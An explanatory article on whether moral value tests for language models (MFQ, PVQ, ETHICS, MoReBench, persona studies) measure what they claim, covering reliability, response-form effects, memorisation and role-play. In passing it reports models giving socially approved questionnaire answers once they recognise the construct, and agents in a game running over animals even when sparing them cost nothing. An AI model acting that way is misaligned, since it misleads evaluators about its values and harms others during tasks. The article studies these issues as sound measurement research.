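# Construct validity of moral value measures for language models

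## What value tests for language models claim, and what validity means

A value test is a set of moral questions, dilemmas or judgements that researchers give a language model to describe what it tends to favour. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. Nobody can directly observe that attribute, called the construct. An example is how much weight a model gives to fairness. A model's "value" here means a lasting tendency to favour some considerations over others across situations and wordings. The word implies nothing about whether the model experiences anything.

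Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short scenes of people behaving badly. In one, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. The models rated how wrong each scene was, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and had to begin each reply with the digit. Kirgis put each question to most of the models ten times and averaged the digits. Scott Clifford and colleagues had published ratings of the same scenes by a representative sample of Americans in 2015. If a model averaged a hypothetical 2.9 on the school play scene and the Americans averaged 2.4, the model's rating would be half a point higher than theirs.

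Kirgis then averaged the gaps separately for scenes about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Models scored above the human average on care, fairness and liberty and below it on the other three. Kirgis presents this as one of the paper's main findings, writing that most models "value traditionally liberal foundations of care and fairness more strongly" than conservative ones, with the human average as the baseline.

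The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion goes beyond the ratings a model typed about a school play. It attributes a lasting tendency to the model, which should also appear in other scenes, other formats, and replies to users who never asked for a rating. Kirgis concedes that assigning values to models is "undeniably a fraught task". Construct validation tests whether the ratings justify the conclusion.

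### The kinds of measure

| Kind of measure | Sample item | What becomes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Human questionnaire: Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) | How relevant to right and wrong is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally"? | Total or average rating for each moral domain |
| Human questionnaire: Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) | "It is important to her to have a good time." How much like you is she? | Average similarity rating for each value |
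| Labelled moral judgement | "I read my flatmate's diary while she was out." Acceptable or wrong? | Share of answers that match the label from human annotators |
| Dilemma | A nurse learns that a close friend on the ward is stealing painkillers. Should she report her? | Share of answers that favour each consideration |
| Forced choice | Which should count for more in this reply, the user's independence or the user's safety? | How often each value wins, or its rank |
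| Scored free text | A request to describe a named political figure | Moral praise and blame in the description |

The diary, the nurse and the choice between independence and safety are invented examples. *STONIC* (2026), a proposal for profiling models' values, lists existing scenario benchmarks on permissibility, social norms, rights and duties. When such a benchmark has an answer key, a high score shows first of all that the model can tell what the annotators thought. Someone who knew what they thought but didn't care about morality could also get full marks. The two questionnaires have no right answers, so they avoid this problem but have others.

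Forced choices prevent respondents from calling everything important, as they can on a rating scale. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses a related method, the Q-sort, in which the respondent spreads value statements over a scale from −4 to +4. Each step holds a limited number of statements, so one can move up only if another moves down. Free text restricts the model least but takes the most work to score. *GYROval* (2026), which compares value instruments for models, includes a study by Buyl and colleagues that had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then analysed the moral assessments in the descriptions. Kirgis also scored the comments that models added to their numeric answers, by measuring how close the comments' words were to terms such as "care" or "harm" in a numerical map of word meanings.

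Each row of the table is a method, or way of measuring. A trait is what the researcher wants to measure with it, such as care or respect for authority.

### The theories behind the two questionnaires

Moral foundations theory grew out of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2001 argument that quick intuitions drive moral judgement more than reasoning does. Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek then proposed five sources of such intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity (which some papers call sanctity). Later work added liberty. In American samples, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, the "individualizing" foundations, while conservatives spread their weight more evenly over all five. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has 30 scored items. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to moral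 judgement, and in the other half they rate how much they agree with a statement. Each foundation's score comes from six items, each answered from 0 to 5. Two further questions, one about being good at maths, are there only to catch people who are not paying attention.

The sheet gives average scores per item for politically moderate Americans of about 3.4 for care, 3.4 for fairness, 2.7 for loyalty, 2.8 for authority and 2.1 for purity. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the same items to 15 models and got averages of 4.1, 4.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.0, in the same order. These averages only partly match the liberal profile. According to the sheet, liberals score only "a bit higher" than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the other three foundations, whereas the models score far higher on the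 first two and barely lower on the rest. Norms from 2008 are a weak basis for comparison, but the mismatch is a reason not to give models a human label when only part of the pattern fits.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of values covers more than morality. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. It distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (concern for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Some of these conflict, as when pursuing success gets in the way of helping a friend, and Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle according to such conflicts. The PVQ measures them indirectly by asking respondents to compare themselves with people described in one or two sentences. *A Repository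 of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The 57-item version can also divide the ten values into 19. The order of a respondent's priorities is usually what matters, not the raw ratings, because people act on trade-offs among values.

Parts of Schwartz's theory do not carry over to software, because it ties values to emotion and derives them from the needs of organisms, social interaction and group survival. The working definition of a model's value keeps only stability across situations and the order of priorities. It is an empirical question whether Schwartz's ten categories, or Haidt's five, describe a model's tendencies well.

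### Reliability, validity and a faulty scale

Most of that evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose ten models take two tests of care. The correlation is +1 if scores on the two tests rise in step, −1 if scores on one fall in step as scores on the other rise, and about 0 if scores on one don't help predict scores on the other. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for, so a correlation of .50 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

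Reliability is how consistent a score is across repetitions, items or equivalent forms, while validity concerns what the score means. A measure can be highly reliable and still wrong. For example, if a bathroom scale reads 4 kg too high, someone who weighs 70 kg might step on it four times and get 74.0, 74.1, 73.9 and 74.0. The scale would still put people in the right order, and its readings would correlate almost perfectly with true weight, so a study that looked only at correlations would miss the error.

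Now suppose the scale is accurate, but people step on it with their luggage. Ada weighs 60 kg and carries a 20 kg suitcase, while Ben weighs 72 kg and carries nothing. The scale shows 80 kg for Ada and 72 kg for Ben every time, so the order is wrong too. The first fault casts doubt on claims such as "models care more than people do", and the second also casts doubt on claims such as "this model cares more than that one".

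Models can be extremely reliable in the narrow sense of giving consistent answers to a repeated question. Costa and colleagues had each model play up to 100 characters and answer every MFQ item ten times as each character. The typical spread between repetitions was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for DeepSeek V3. Without a character to play, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 2.00 on care with no spread, while the other 14 models scored between 3.50 and 5.00. Its score could mean that the model gives care little weight, or it could equally mean that training steers it to a middling digit when someone asks for its moral opinions. Repeating the same question more times would not distinguish between these explanations.

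Agreement between items is a second form of reliability. Psychologists often measure it with alpha, which is near 0 when answers to items meant for the same value are unrelated and approaches 1 when they are strongly correlated. Schwartz reports an average alpha of .64 for the 40-item PVQ in people. This is modest because a few items have to cover a broad value, though a higher alpha is not always better.

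### Where the ideas come from

Early testers mostly judged a test by its correlation with an outside criterion, as when an employer compares scores on a block-sorting test with later work. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addressed attributes for which no adequate criterion exists. Its example is a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The investigator then finds that the test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this whole pattern better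 than ambition does.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of predicted relations that link a construct to other constructs and to observations. Moral foundations theory supplies a small one, in which care and fairness should correlate with each other, as should loyalty, authority and sanctity. Kirgis found strong correlations across models among loyalty, authority and sanctity, but not between care and fairness. When a prediction fails in this way, the test or the theory may be at fault, and we cannot tell which from the correlation alone.

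The two psychologists also wanted validity stated as a degree. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, and .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity. Squaring these correlations implies that 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity and, tentatively, that 36 per cent is relevant, so the relevant share lies between 36 and 84 per cent. They also warned that "rationalization is not construct validation" and that high agreement among items may lower validity.

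*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a study design for finding rival explanations of test scores. Every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, and differences between scores that come from the method are called method variance. Convergent validity is evidence that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure can be distinguished from measures of other things. To examine both at once, a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

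Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar methods, and validity is agreement between very different ones. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured both kinds of agreement in eight open models. The value rankings from the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) correlated at .74 on average. The researchers then ranked the same values by how probable each model made certain replies to real user queries. Earlier work with human raters had linked these replies to particular values. This ranking correlated with the 40-item PVQ ranking at .31.

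By the 1980s textbooks described several types of validity. Messick argued in *Validity* (1987) that there is only one, construct validity, and that the others supply evidence for it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he attributes validity to the meaning of the scores rather than to the test, because scores also depend on who responds and in what setting. Decades of work with human respondents therefore do not validate the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) for language models. Someone has to show measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the construct in the same way in both populations. Messick names two ways a score can fail. The test may leave out part of the construct, or it may also measure something outside it.

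### Rival explanations for a value score

A language model's score on a value test can reflect at least five factors other than its values: the form of the question, general ability, socially desirable self-description, memorised test material, and role-play. The score is a valid measure of values only if none of these explains it.

A response-form effect is a shift in answers caused by wording, option order, labels or answer format while the question's meaning stays the same. People show these effects too. Cronbach and Meehl mention a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on a habit of marking "probably true" rather than "certainly true", regardless of the item's content. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) used data from 464,229 respondents and found that a statistical model of the MFQ fitted much better once it allowed for the difference between the relevance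 items and the agreement items. For language models, the form also includes the language in which the question is asked. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models' MFQ profiles differ considerably across six languages, with an unusual rise in sanctity in Hindi, and does not treat the questionnaire as direct evidence of a moral orientation.

General ability could explain a model's score wherever an item takes skill to read or has a correct answer. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s whose parts correlated with a test of mental alertness at least as well as with one another, so there was no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait. Kirgis found that each provider's larger and more capable models differ more from the human average. Their values may have shifted, or better reading and heavier training may have changed their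 answers without changing their values. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks, where general ability could also explain the scores.

Developers train models to present themselves well, and Song and colleagues found that standard questionnaire items contain explicit cues that let models recognise the construct and give the approved answer. When the researchers reworded the items to hide the construct, models' answers to items about the same construct became less consistent. Some of the agreement between items that is taken as evidence of a stable disposition may therefore come from models recognising the topic.

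Memorisation is easy to suspect but harder to establish. The MFQ is on the open web as a single sheet with its items, its scoring grid, the average scores of moderates and a note on how liberals and conservatives differ. A model's web training data could therefore include both the questions and the profile expected of each kind of respondent. Messick's example of this problem is a sight-reading test given to a musician who already knows the piece. Exposure alone does not prove that the published profile changed a model's score, so new items with the same content are useful.

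Role-play can greatly change a model's scores. In a study by Costa and colleagues, the same models answering the same questions averaged 1.95 out of 5 on purity without a persona and 4.40 when the prompt gave them one particular persona. A human actor could also answer differently in character, so the result does not refute the lower score, but it raises the question of whether that score belongs to the model or to the assistant character it plays by default. Users can also supply a role without meaning to. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which models fit their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

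### How often benchmark papers give validity evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark builders deal with these questions. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened them down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each. Two people reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

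| What the benchmark papers did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

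Roughly 207 of the 445 papers offered no evidence that their benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Some of the others offered little, since the reviewers also gave credit to papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Nearly half of the definitions were contested, a common problem in alignment benchmarks, and the reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example. Only 8.1 per cent of the sample, about 36 papers, concerned alignment, so these figures describe benchmark practice in general and do not give a rate for value tests.

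*GYROval* lists the evidence of reliability that each study of value tests offers, and large studies do not always offer many kinds. Zhang and Han gathered more than 50,000 observations from 30 models with a 57-item Schwartz survey, but their evidence consists of repeated trials and a correlation of .67 between survey results and a direction in a model's internal activity. Rozen and colleagues gave six models the longest version of the PVQ and recovered the arrangement of values known from people, but only under one prompting strategy. *GYROval* therefore limits that finding to "the model-under-prompt", which is a much narrower claim than one about what the models value.

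## Stating what the score is supposed to show

Validation starts with writing down what a score will mean before testing any model. A researcher who decides afterwards can choose whichever meaning fits the results. Builders of moral tests often leave this vague. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets for testing models' moral judgement. For nine of them, the creators only named a moral theory, and for eight others they gave no theoretical basis. The survey counted a theory as defined if it came with even one sentence of explanation.

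### Four claims and the evidence for each

Suppose a model gives the approved answer to 90 of 100 everyday moral questions. People could cite that result to support any of four claims, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows what people judge right | Correct predictions of a named group's judgements on new cases | Success only on published cases |
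| It endorses a view when asked | The same stance across wordings and answer formats | A change of stance when only the option labels change |
| It acts on a value | Choices in tasks where acting on the value costs something | Abandoning the value as soon as it has a price |
| It reasons well about morals | Finding and weighing the relevant considerations | Verdicts that shift with irrelevant details |

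One of these claims can be true while another is false. Someone who sincerely praises honesty may lie when the truth would hurt them, and many decent people argue badly about ethics.

*AI Psychometrics*, a 2024 study, made the second claim by giving several models the MFQ and treating their answers as reported moral beliefs. The models stressed authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did. Kirgis later found the reverse with different models and questions. Both results may be correct, but each supports only a claim about what particular models endorse when asked in a particular way. *HarvestBench* (2026) addressed the third claim with a game in which agents could pay to avoid killing animals. Some models ran over animals even when sparing them cost nothing.

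Michael Kane, an educational measurement researcher, developed the argument-based approach to validation to check such claims. The investigator writes out every inference that leads from the raw answers to the final decision, then looks for evidence for each, starting with the most doubtful. There are usually four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and use.

A housing charity might want a model to answer tenants' letters and to put honesty above sparing people's feelings. The charity gives the model 40 dilemmas in which the two conflict, and the model picks honesty in 30 of them, or 75 per cent. Scoring is the step from the model's replies to that number. If the marking program mistook four refusals for choices of honesty, the correct figure is 26 out of 36, or 72 per cent. Generalisation is the step from these 40 dilemmas to all similar ones. With so few items, the usual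 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 88 per cent. That interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of dilemmas, and changes in wording can add more. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers.

Extrapolation is the step from picking an option in a test to writing a letter. To check it, the charity would need cases where the truth is unwelcome, such as a tenant whose appeal is bound to fail, and would have to see whether the model's letters admit it. The last step is use. Even if the model is honest in 75 per cent of real letters, someone has to decide whether that is good enough, given the harm a comforting falsehood could do to a tenant. A score can be good enough for choosing between two models without justifying the use of either.

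Some claims don't need all four steps. A researcher can stop at generalisation when claiming that a model knows what people judge right, provided the sample of cases is broad. The claim that a model acts on a value also requires extrapolation, and stated values often differ from enacted ones.

### What has the value

The written claim also has to specify what the value belongs to. A language model is a network, a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on text. Further training gives it a default character, the helpful assistant that most users meet. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, which is instructions placed before each conversation.

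Suppose the model in the charity's test picks honesty 75 per cent of the time with no system prompt, 77 per cent with the charity's own prompt, and 35 per cent with a prompt that tells it to play a pushy salesman. For a claim about the model under the charity's prompt, only the 77 per cent matters. For a claim about the assistant character, the 35 per cent need not count against it if the salesman is treated as a different character. A claim that the network itself favours honesty is hard to defend, because the same network produced all three results.

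*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on work by Julia Haas and colleagues to explain that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may not have a stable standpoint. Any claim about a model that goes beyond a single prompt therefore needs evidence from many prompts, and the researcher has to say in advance which prompts count as changing the character.

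### Content validity and the ETHICS benchmark

Once the claim is written down, someone can compare the test items with it. Content validity is how well the items cover what the test is named after without also covering other things. Careful readers can check this without computing correlations.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early benchmark of more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, virtue ethics, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, and utilitarianism by how much well-being they produce. Paid online workers wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers labelled them again, and the researchers threw out examples on which the workers disagreed.

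In one deontology item, somebody asks a person to walk the dog, and the model has to judge whether the person's excuse for not doing it is reasonable. It is reasonable to say that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs. The utilitarianism items are pairs of scenarios ranked by pleasantness. For example, learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranks above learning it at your wedding.

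Hendrycks and colleagues made only the first of the four claims. They wanted to assess a model's "knowledge of basic concepts of morality", and they restricted the test to clear-cut cases and to English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. In the test, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have to do it.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, tested whether the items support even that claim. Both trained as academic philosophers. They drew 100 random items from each of the three parts named after moral theories and labelled them afresh. These are the most common faults they counted:

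| Fault | Part of ETHICS | Share of the 100 sampled items |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors disagreed with the workers' label | Utilitarianism | 19% |
| The item needs more context to answer correctly | Utilitarianism | 17% |
| The item needs more context to answer correctly | Deontology | 8% |
| Knowing what is physically impossible is enough to answer | Deontology | 18% |

None of these figures describes ETHICS as a whole. The audit left out justice and commonsense morality and gave no comparable percentages for virtue ethics. The samples are also small, so although the figure for the utilitarianism pairs is 19 per cent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 28 per cent.

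The utilitarianism items ask which of two events a typical American would find more pleasant. A philosophy degree is little help with that, so it is unclear whose labels are better. The auditors regard theirs as more expert than the workers', which is reasonable for questions of moral theory. Whoever is right, a model that agreed with the auditors on all 100 pairs would score 81 per cent, and differences between models above that level may show only which model better predicts the workers' tastes.

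The 18 deontology items are a clearer fault. An invented example is refusing to feed a cat because it is the size of a house. A model that knows which excuses are physically impossible, but nothing about duties, could get those 18 items right and half of the other 82 by guessing. It would score 59 per cent, against 50 for pure guessing, and the extra nine points would measure something other than ethics. Missing context causes a different problem, because the model has to guess what the label-writers had in mind.

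Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object that the parts don't match the theories they are named after. Every serious moral theory addresses rules, character and consequences, but the theories differ in which they treat as basic. Rule utilitarians, for instance, follow rules, but choose them by their effects on well-being, so an item about whether an excuse is reasonable cannot distinguish a rule utilitarian from a deontologist. Ranking events by pleasantness covers only hedonism, the version of utilitarianism in which only pleasure and pain matter. Even a perfect score on the utilitarianism part would therefore not show that a model is utilitarian. Hendrycks and colleagues did not say that it would, but the part's name could lead readers to think so.

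These faults have spread to other datasets. Clausen and colleagues traced most of the 45 datasets in their survey back to ETHICS and two others, which also rely heavily on Reddit posts and paid online workers. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, is among the datasets that draw on ETHICS. If two such tests share items, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is valid.

### Right answers and right reasons

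Better items would still not show how a model arrives at its answers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, the researchers expect evidence of competence to be the best available evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. A model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons may fail on unfamiliar cases.

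The roadmap describes three obstacles. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises the first, the facsimile problem, as the concern that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Because models may have memorised the classic cases, Haas and colleagues want new questions designed so that models can't answer them by imitation. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to repeat each case in several wordings and formats.

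The second obstacle is that morality has many dimensions. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose changing both morally relevant and irrelevant details to see which ones alter the model's answer.

A hypothetical result shows why both kinds are necessary. Two models each judge 50 cases, then judge them again with a relevant detail changed, and again with an irrelevant detail changed. Both models change their verdict after 45 of the 50 relevant changes, so they seem equally sensitive to reasons on that measure. After the irrelevant changes, the first model changes its verdict in 3 cases and the second in 30. Because the second model often changes its verdict when it shouldn't, the first model's results are much stronger evidence of sensitivity to reasons, although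 it could still have learned which details usually matter without being able to say why.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that this kind of test can change how models compare with people. On standard short cases, where the morally important features stand out, models generally did better than people with no training in ethics. When the researchers buried those features among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people, so their results on the standard cases had depended partly on the important features being easy to spot.

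The third obstacle is pluralism, since moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can remove this obstacle, and they suggest an international effort to write separate evaluations for different cultures.

### Scoring the reasoning itself

*MoReBench* (2025) attempts to score moral reasoning directly. It contains 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks the model for advice, and in the rest the model has to act on its own. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about these cases should include or avoid. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit. A second expert reviewed every list of criteria.

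Another language model then judges which criteria the reasoning meets, and the conclusion does not have to match a set answer. Suppose a dilemma has criteria weighted +3, +2, +1 and −2. Reasoning that meets the first and third, misses the second and avoids the fault described in the fourth earns 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 per cent.

In one dilemma, an AI chess tutor must decide whether to help its students less because they have stopped thinking for themselves, even though they need to do well in a tournament soon. In their summary of the benchmark for the company Scale AI, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned the harm to learning but dropped it before reaching a conclusion. GPT-5-mini's response described the trade-off and based its proposal on it.

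The benchmark went through several checks that most moral tests do not. Experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for 30 of the cases, and the scores separated the three levels. Other experts then wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of strong arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, so the criteria do not seem to reward one side, though 30 cases are too few to reveal a small bias. The results for the judge are less reassuring, since in the group of responses where it did worst, it scored 76 out of 100 against a human grader on a measure that combines missed and false detections.

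The reasoning of 14 models from 2025 met, on average, 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm and 47.9 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically, according to the paper's model-by-model table. The paper's text gives lower averages of 77.5 and 41.5 per cent. By either set of figures, the models avoided bad advice far more reliably than they explained how they weighed considerations against each other.

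Researchers disagree about whether that means the models reason poorly. The main scores are based on the text a model writes before its answer or, for closed models, usually on a summary of that text. Smaller models often score higher than larger ones from the same family, perhaps because larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A model's score for the text before its answer only weakly predicted the score for the answer itself. The correlation across models was .21, or .47 after a correction for length, and with so few models even the larger figure could be due to chance.

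Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, blame the wording of the criteria. They had models write their own lists of criteria for 100 of the cases, as the human experts had done. The lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts had included. Four much smaller models reached 81 to 86 per cent, although their ordinary answers to the same cases had scored below 60. So the small models could name considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers.

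Zhu and Lazar then used two models to rewrite the 44 per cent of human criteria that broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some rise was inevitable because looser criteria are easier to meet. The two models that did the rewriting were also among the 13. The top three and bottom three models stayed the same, in the same order. The original scores are therefore better evidence of how well models reason relative to each other than of whether they reason badly. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

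### Whose values the answer key contains

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that an AI system's ethics cannot be benchmarked, because ethics cannot supply the kind of correct answers a benchmark needs. Their example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes at the cost of one life. Most people would pull a switch that diverts it towards one person, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. A utilitarian would act both times, while a follower of Kant would refuse to push. Philosophers invented such cases to bring out conflicts between theories, so a test that marks one answer as correct favours one theory over another. Such a test also presupposes moral realism, the view that moral questions have objectively correct answers, which researchers seldom defend. LaCroix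 and Luccioni would talk about "values" instead of "ethics", because researchers would then have to say which values they mean and whose values they are.

There is a good reply for some of the four claims. A descriptive measure records what a model predicts, endorses or does, which doesn't require deciding which values are correct. Clausen and colleagues recommend that test builders report "agreement" with human judgements instead of the current "accuracy". A result such as "the model agreed with the majority of a sample of American adults on 88 per cent of these cases" requires no assumption about moral truth. It also meets most of LaCroix and Luccioni's request, since it specifies which group's values the model is compared with.

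The reply is much weaker for the claim that a model reasons well, because "well" is itself a value judgement. The roadmap's test of relevant and irrelevant changes has the same difficulty. Everyone agrees that changing a Monday to a Tuesday is irrelevant, but a utilitarian and a Kantian can disagree about whether the number of lives at stake should change a verdict, and somebody has to decide before marking the answers. MoReBench does not specify a correct conclusion, but it still relies on a chosen group of experts to define good reasoning, 83 per cent of whom came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. A high score can support the narrower claim that a model's written reasoning contains most of what those experts wanted to see.

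## Choosing who or what counts as a respondent

Psychologists usually validate a questionnaire by giving it and a second measure to several hundred people and correlating the two sets of scores. This works only if scores vary from person to person. Researchers validating a value test for language models have to decide what to use in place of different people, and they have used four substitutes.

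| Respondent | What makes the scores differ | What agreement between two tests can support |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training, size, developer, answering habits | The tests put models in the same order |
| Personas given to one model | The descriptions and what the model associates with them | The model plays its characters consistently |
| Repeated samples from one model | Chance in the choice of words | Nothing about differences in values |
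| Different contexts for one model | Topic, wording, language, system prompt | The same contexts raise or lower both scores |

Different models are the closest equivalent to different human respondents, but their answers may differ for reasons other than their values. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire. A tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, regardless of the item's content, accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent among 20,993 people. The figures could differ for moral tests.

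Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, show how to separate a model's general tendency to rate high or low from its reactions to particular words. Ten models rated more than 100,000 words five times each on 14 scales, including morality. Because every model rated every word, the researchers could split the variation into a part shared by all models, each model's general tendency, its reactions to particular words, and noise. They needed the repeated ratings to distinguish those reactions from noise. The reactions averaged 16.9 per cent of the variation.

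Repeated runs of one model are much less useful as respondents. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, so the same question can get different answers. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants makes confidence intervals far too narrow. Correlations across repeats can also mislead. If a model takes two tests of care 50 times each in separate conversations, nothing links the seventh run of one test to the seventh run of the other, so the expected correlation is zero even if both tests measure care perfectly.

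A model's scores can change with context, even when the context seems unrelated to values. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, had a version of ChatGPT answer the PVQ after short conversations about chess, grammar, history, a poem or a joke. The topic significantly changed its scores on all ten values. Opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles on music genres changed its scores on nine.

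### Is a model an individual or a population?

Researchers disagree about whether a model resembles one person or many. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws one member. They tried both approaches, giving models personality questionnaires with and without personas. Without personas, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Raising the temperature didn't help. With personas, the answers varied enough, but the items did not form the five groups they form in people.

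Many studies treat a model as an individual. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) does the same. It points out that to treat a model as a population, a researcher has to create the members, as Serapio-García and colleagues did with personas, and the results may depend on the choice of members. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues reject the individual view because irrelevant contexts changed the model's answers more than years of development change people's. They describe a model as a "superposition of perspectives", which can include perspectives that don't belong to a character, such as that of a computer-generated log file. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) treats language models collectively as a population, with each model as a member. Lin thinks models resemble neither individuals nor populations closely enough for researchers to use the usual statistics without justifying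 them.

What counts as a respondent depends mostly on the claim being tested. If the claim is that one model gives care more weight than another, each model is a single observation, however many characters it can play. If the claim is that a model portrays conservatives accurately, each portrayed conservative is an observation. But treating a model as a population of characters has a weakness even when it fits the claim, because the researcher decides how common each kind of character will be. The model contains no list of members that a sample could represent well or badly, whereas a human population exists before anyone surveys it.

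### One model under 200 personas

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models the MFQ and a revised PVQ under 200 personas each. A program picked each persona's attributes at random from lists of ages, religions, occupations and so on. One persona was a divorced 33-year-old farm owner, born in Macao and living in Italy, with the highest income level and no schooling beyond early childhood. The researchers do not claim that the personas match any real population.

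On average, about 60 per cent of a model's answers fell on a single option out of six. Lee and colleagues measured this concentration for each moral foundation with an inertia index, 1 − H / log₂ 6, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. The index is 0 when the answers spread evenly over all six options and 1 when they all fall on one. If half the personas chose one option and half chose another, H would be 1 and the index would be 1 − 1 / 2.58, or about .61. A second measure compares the answers given with and without personas. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common.

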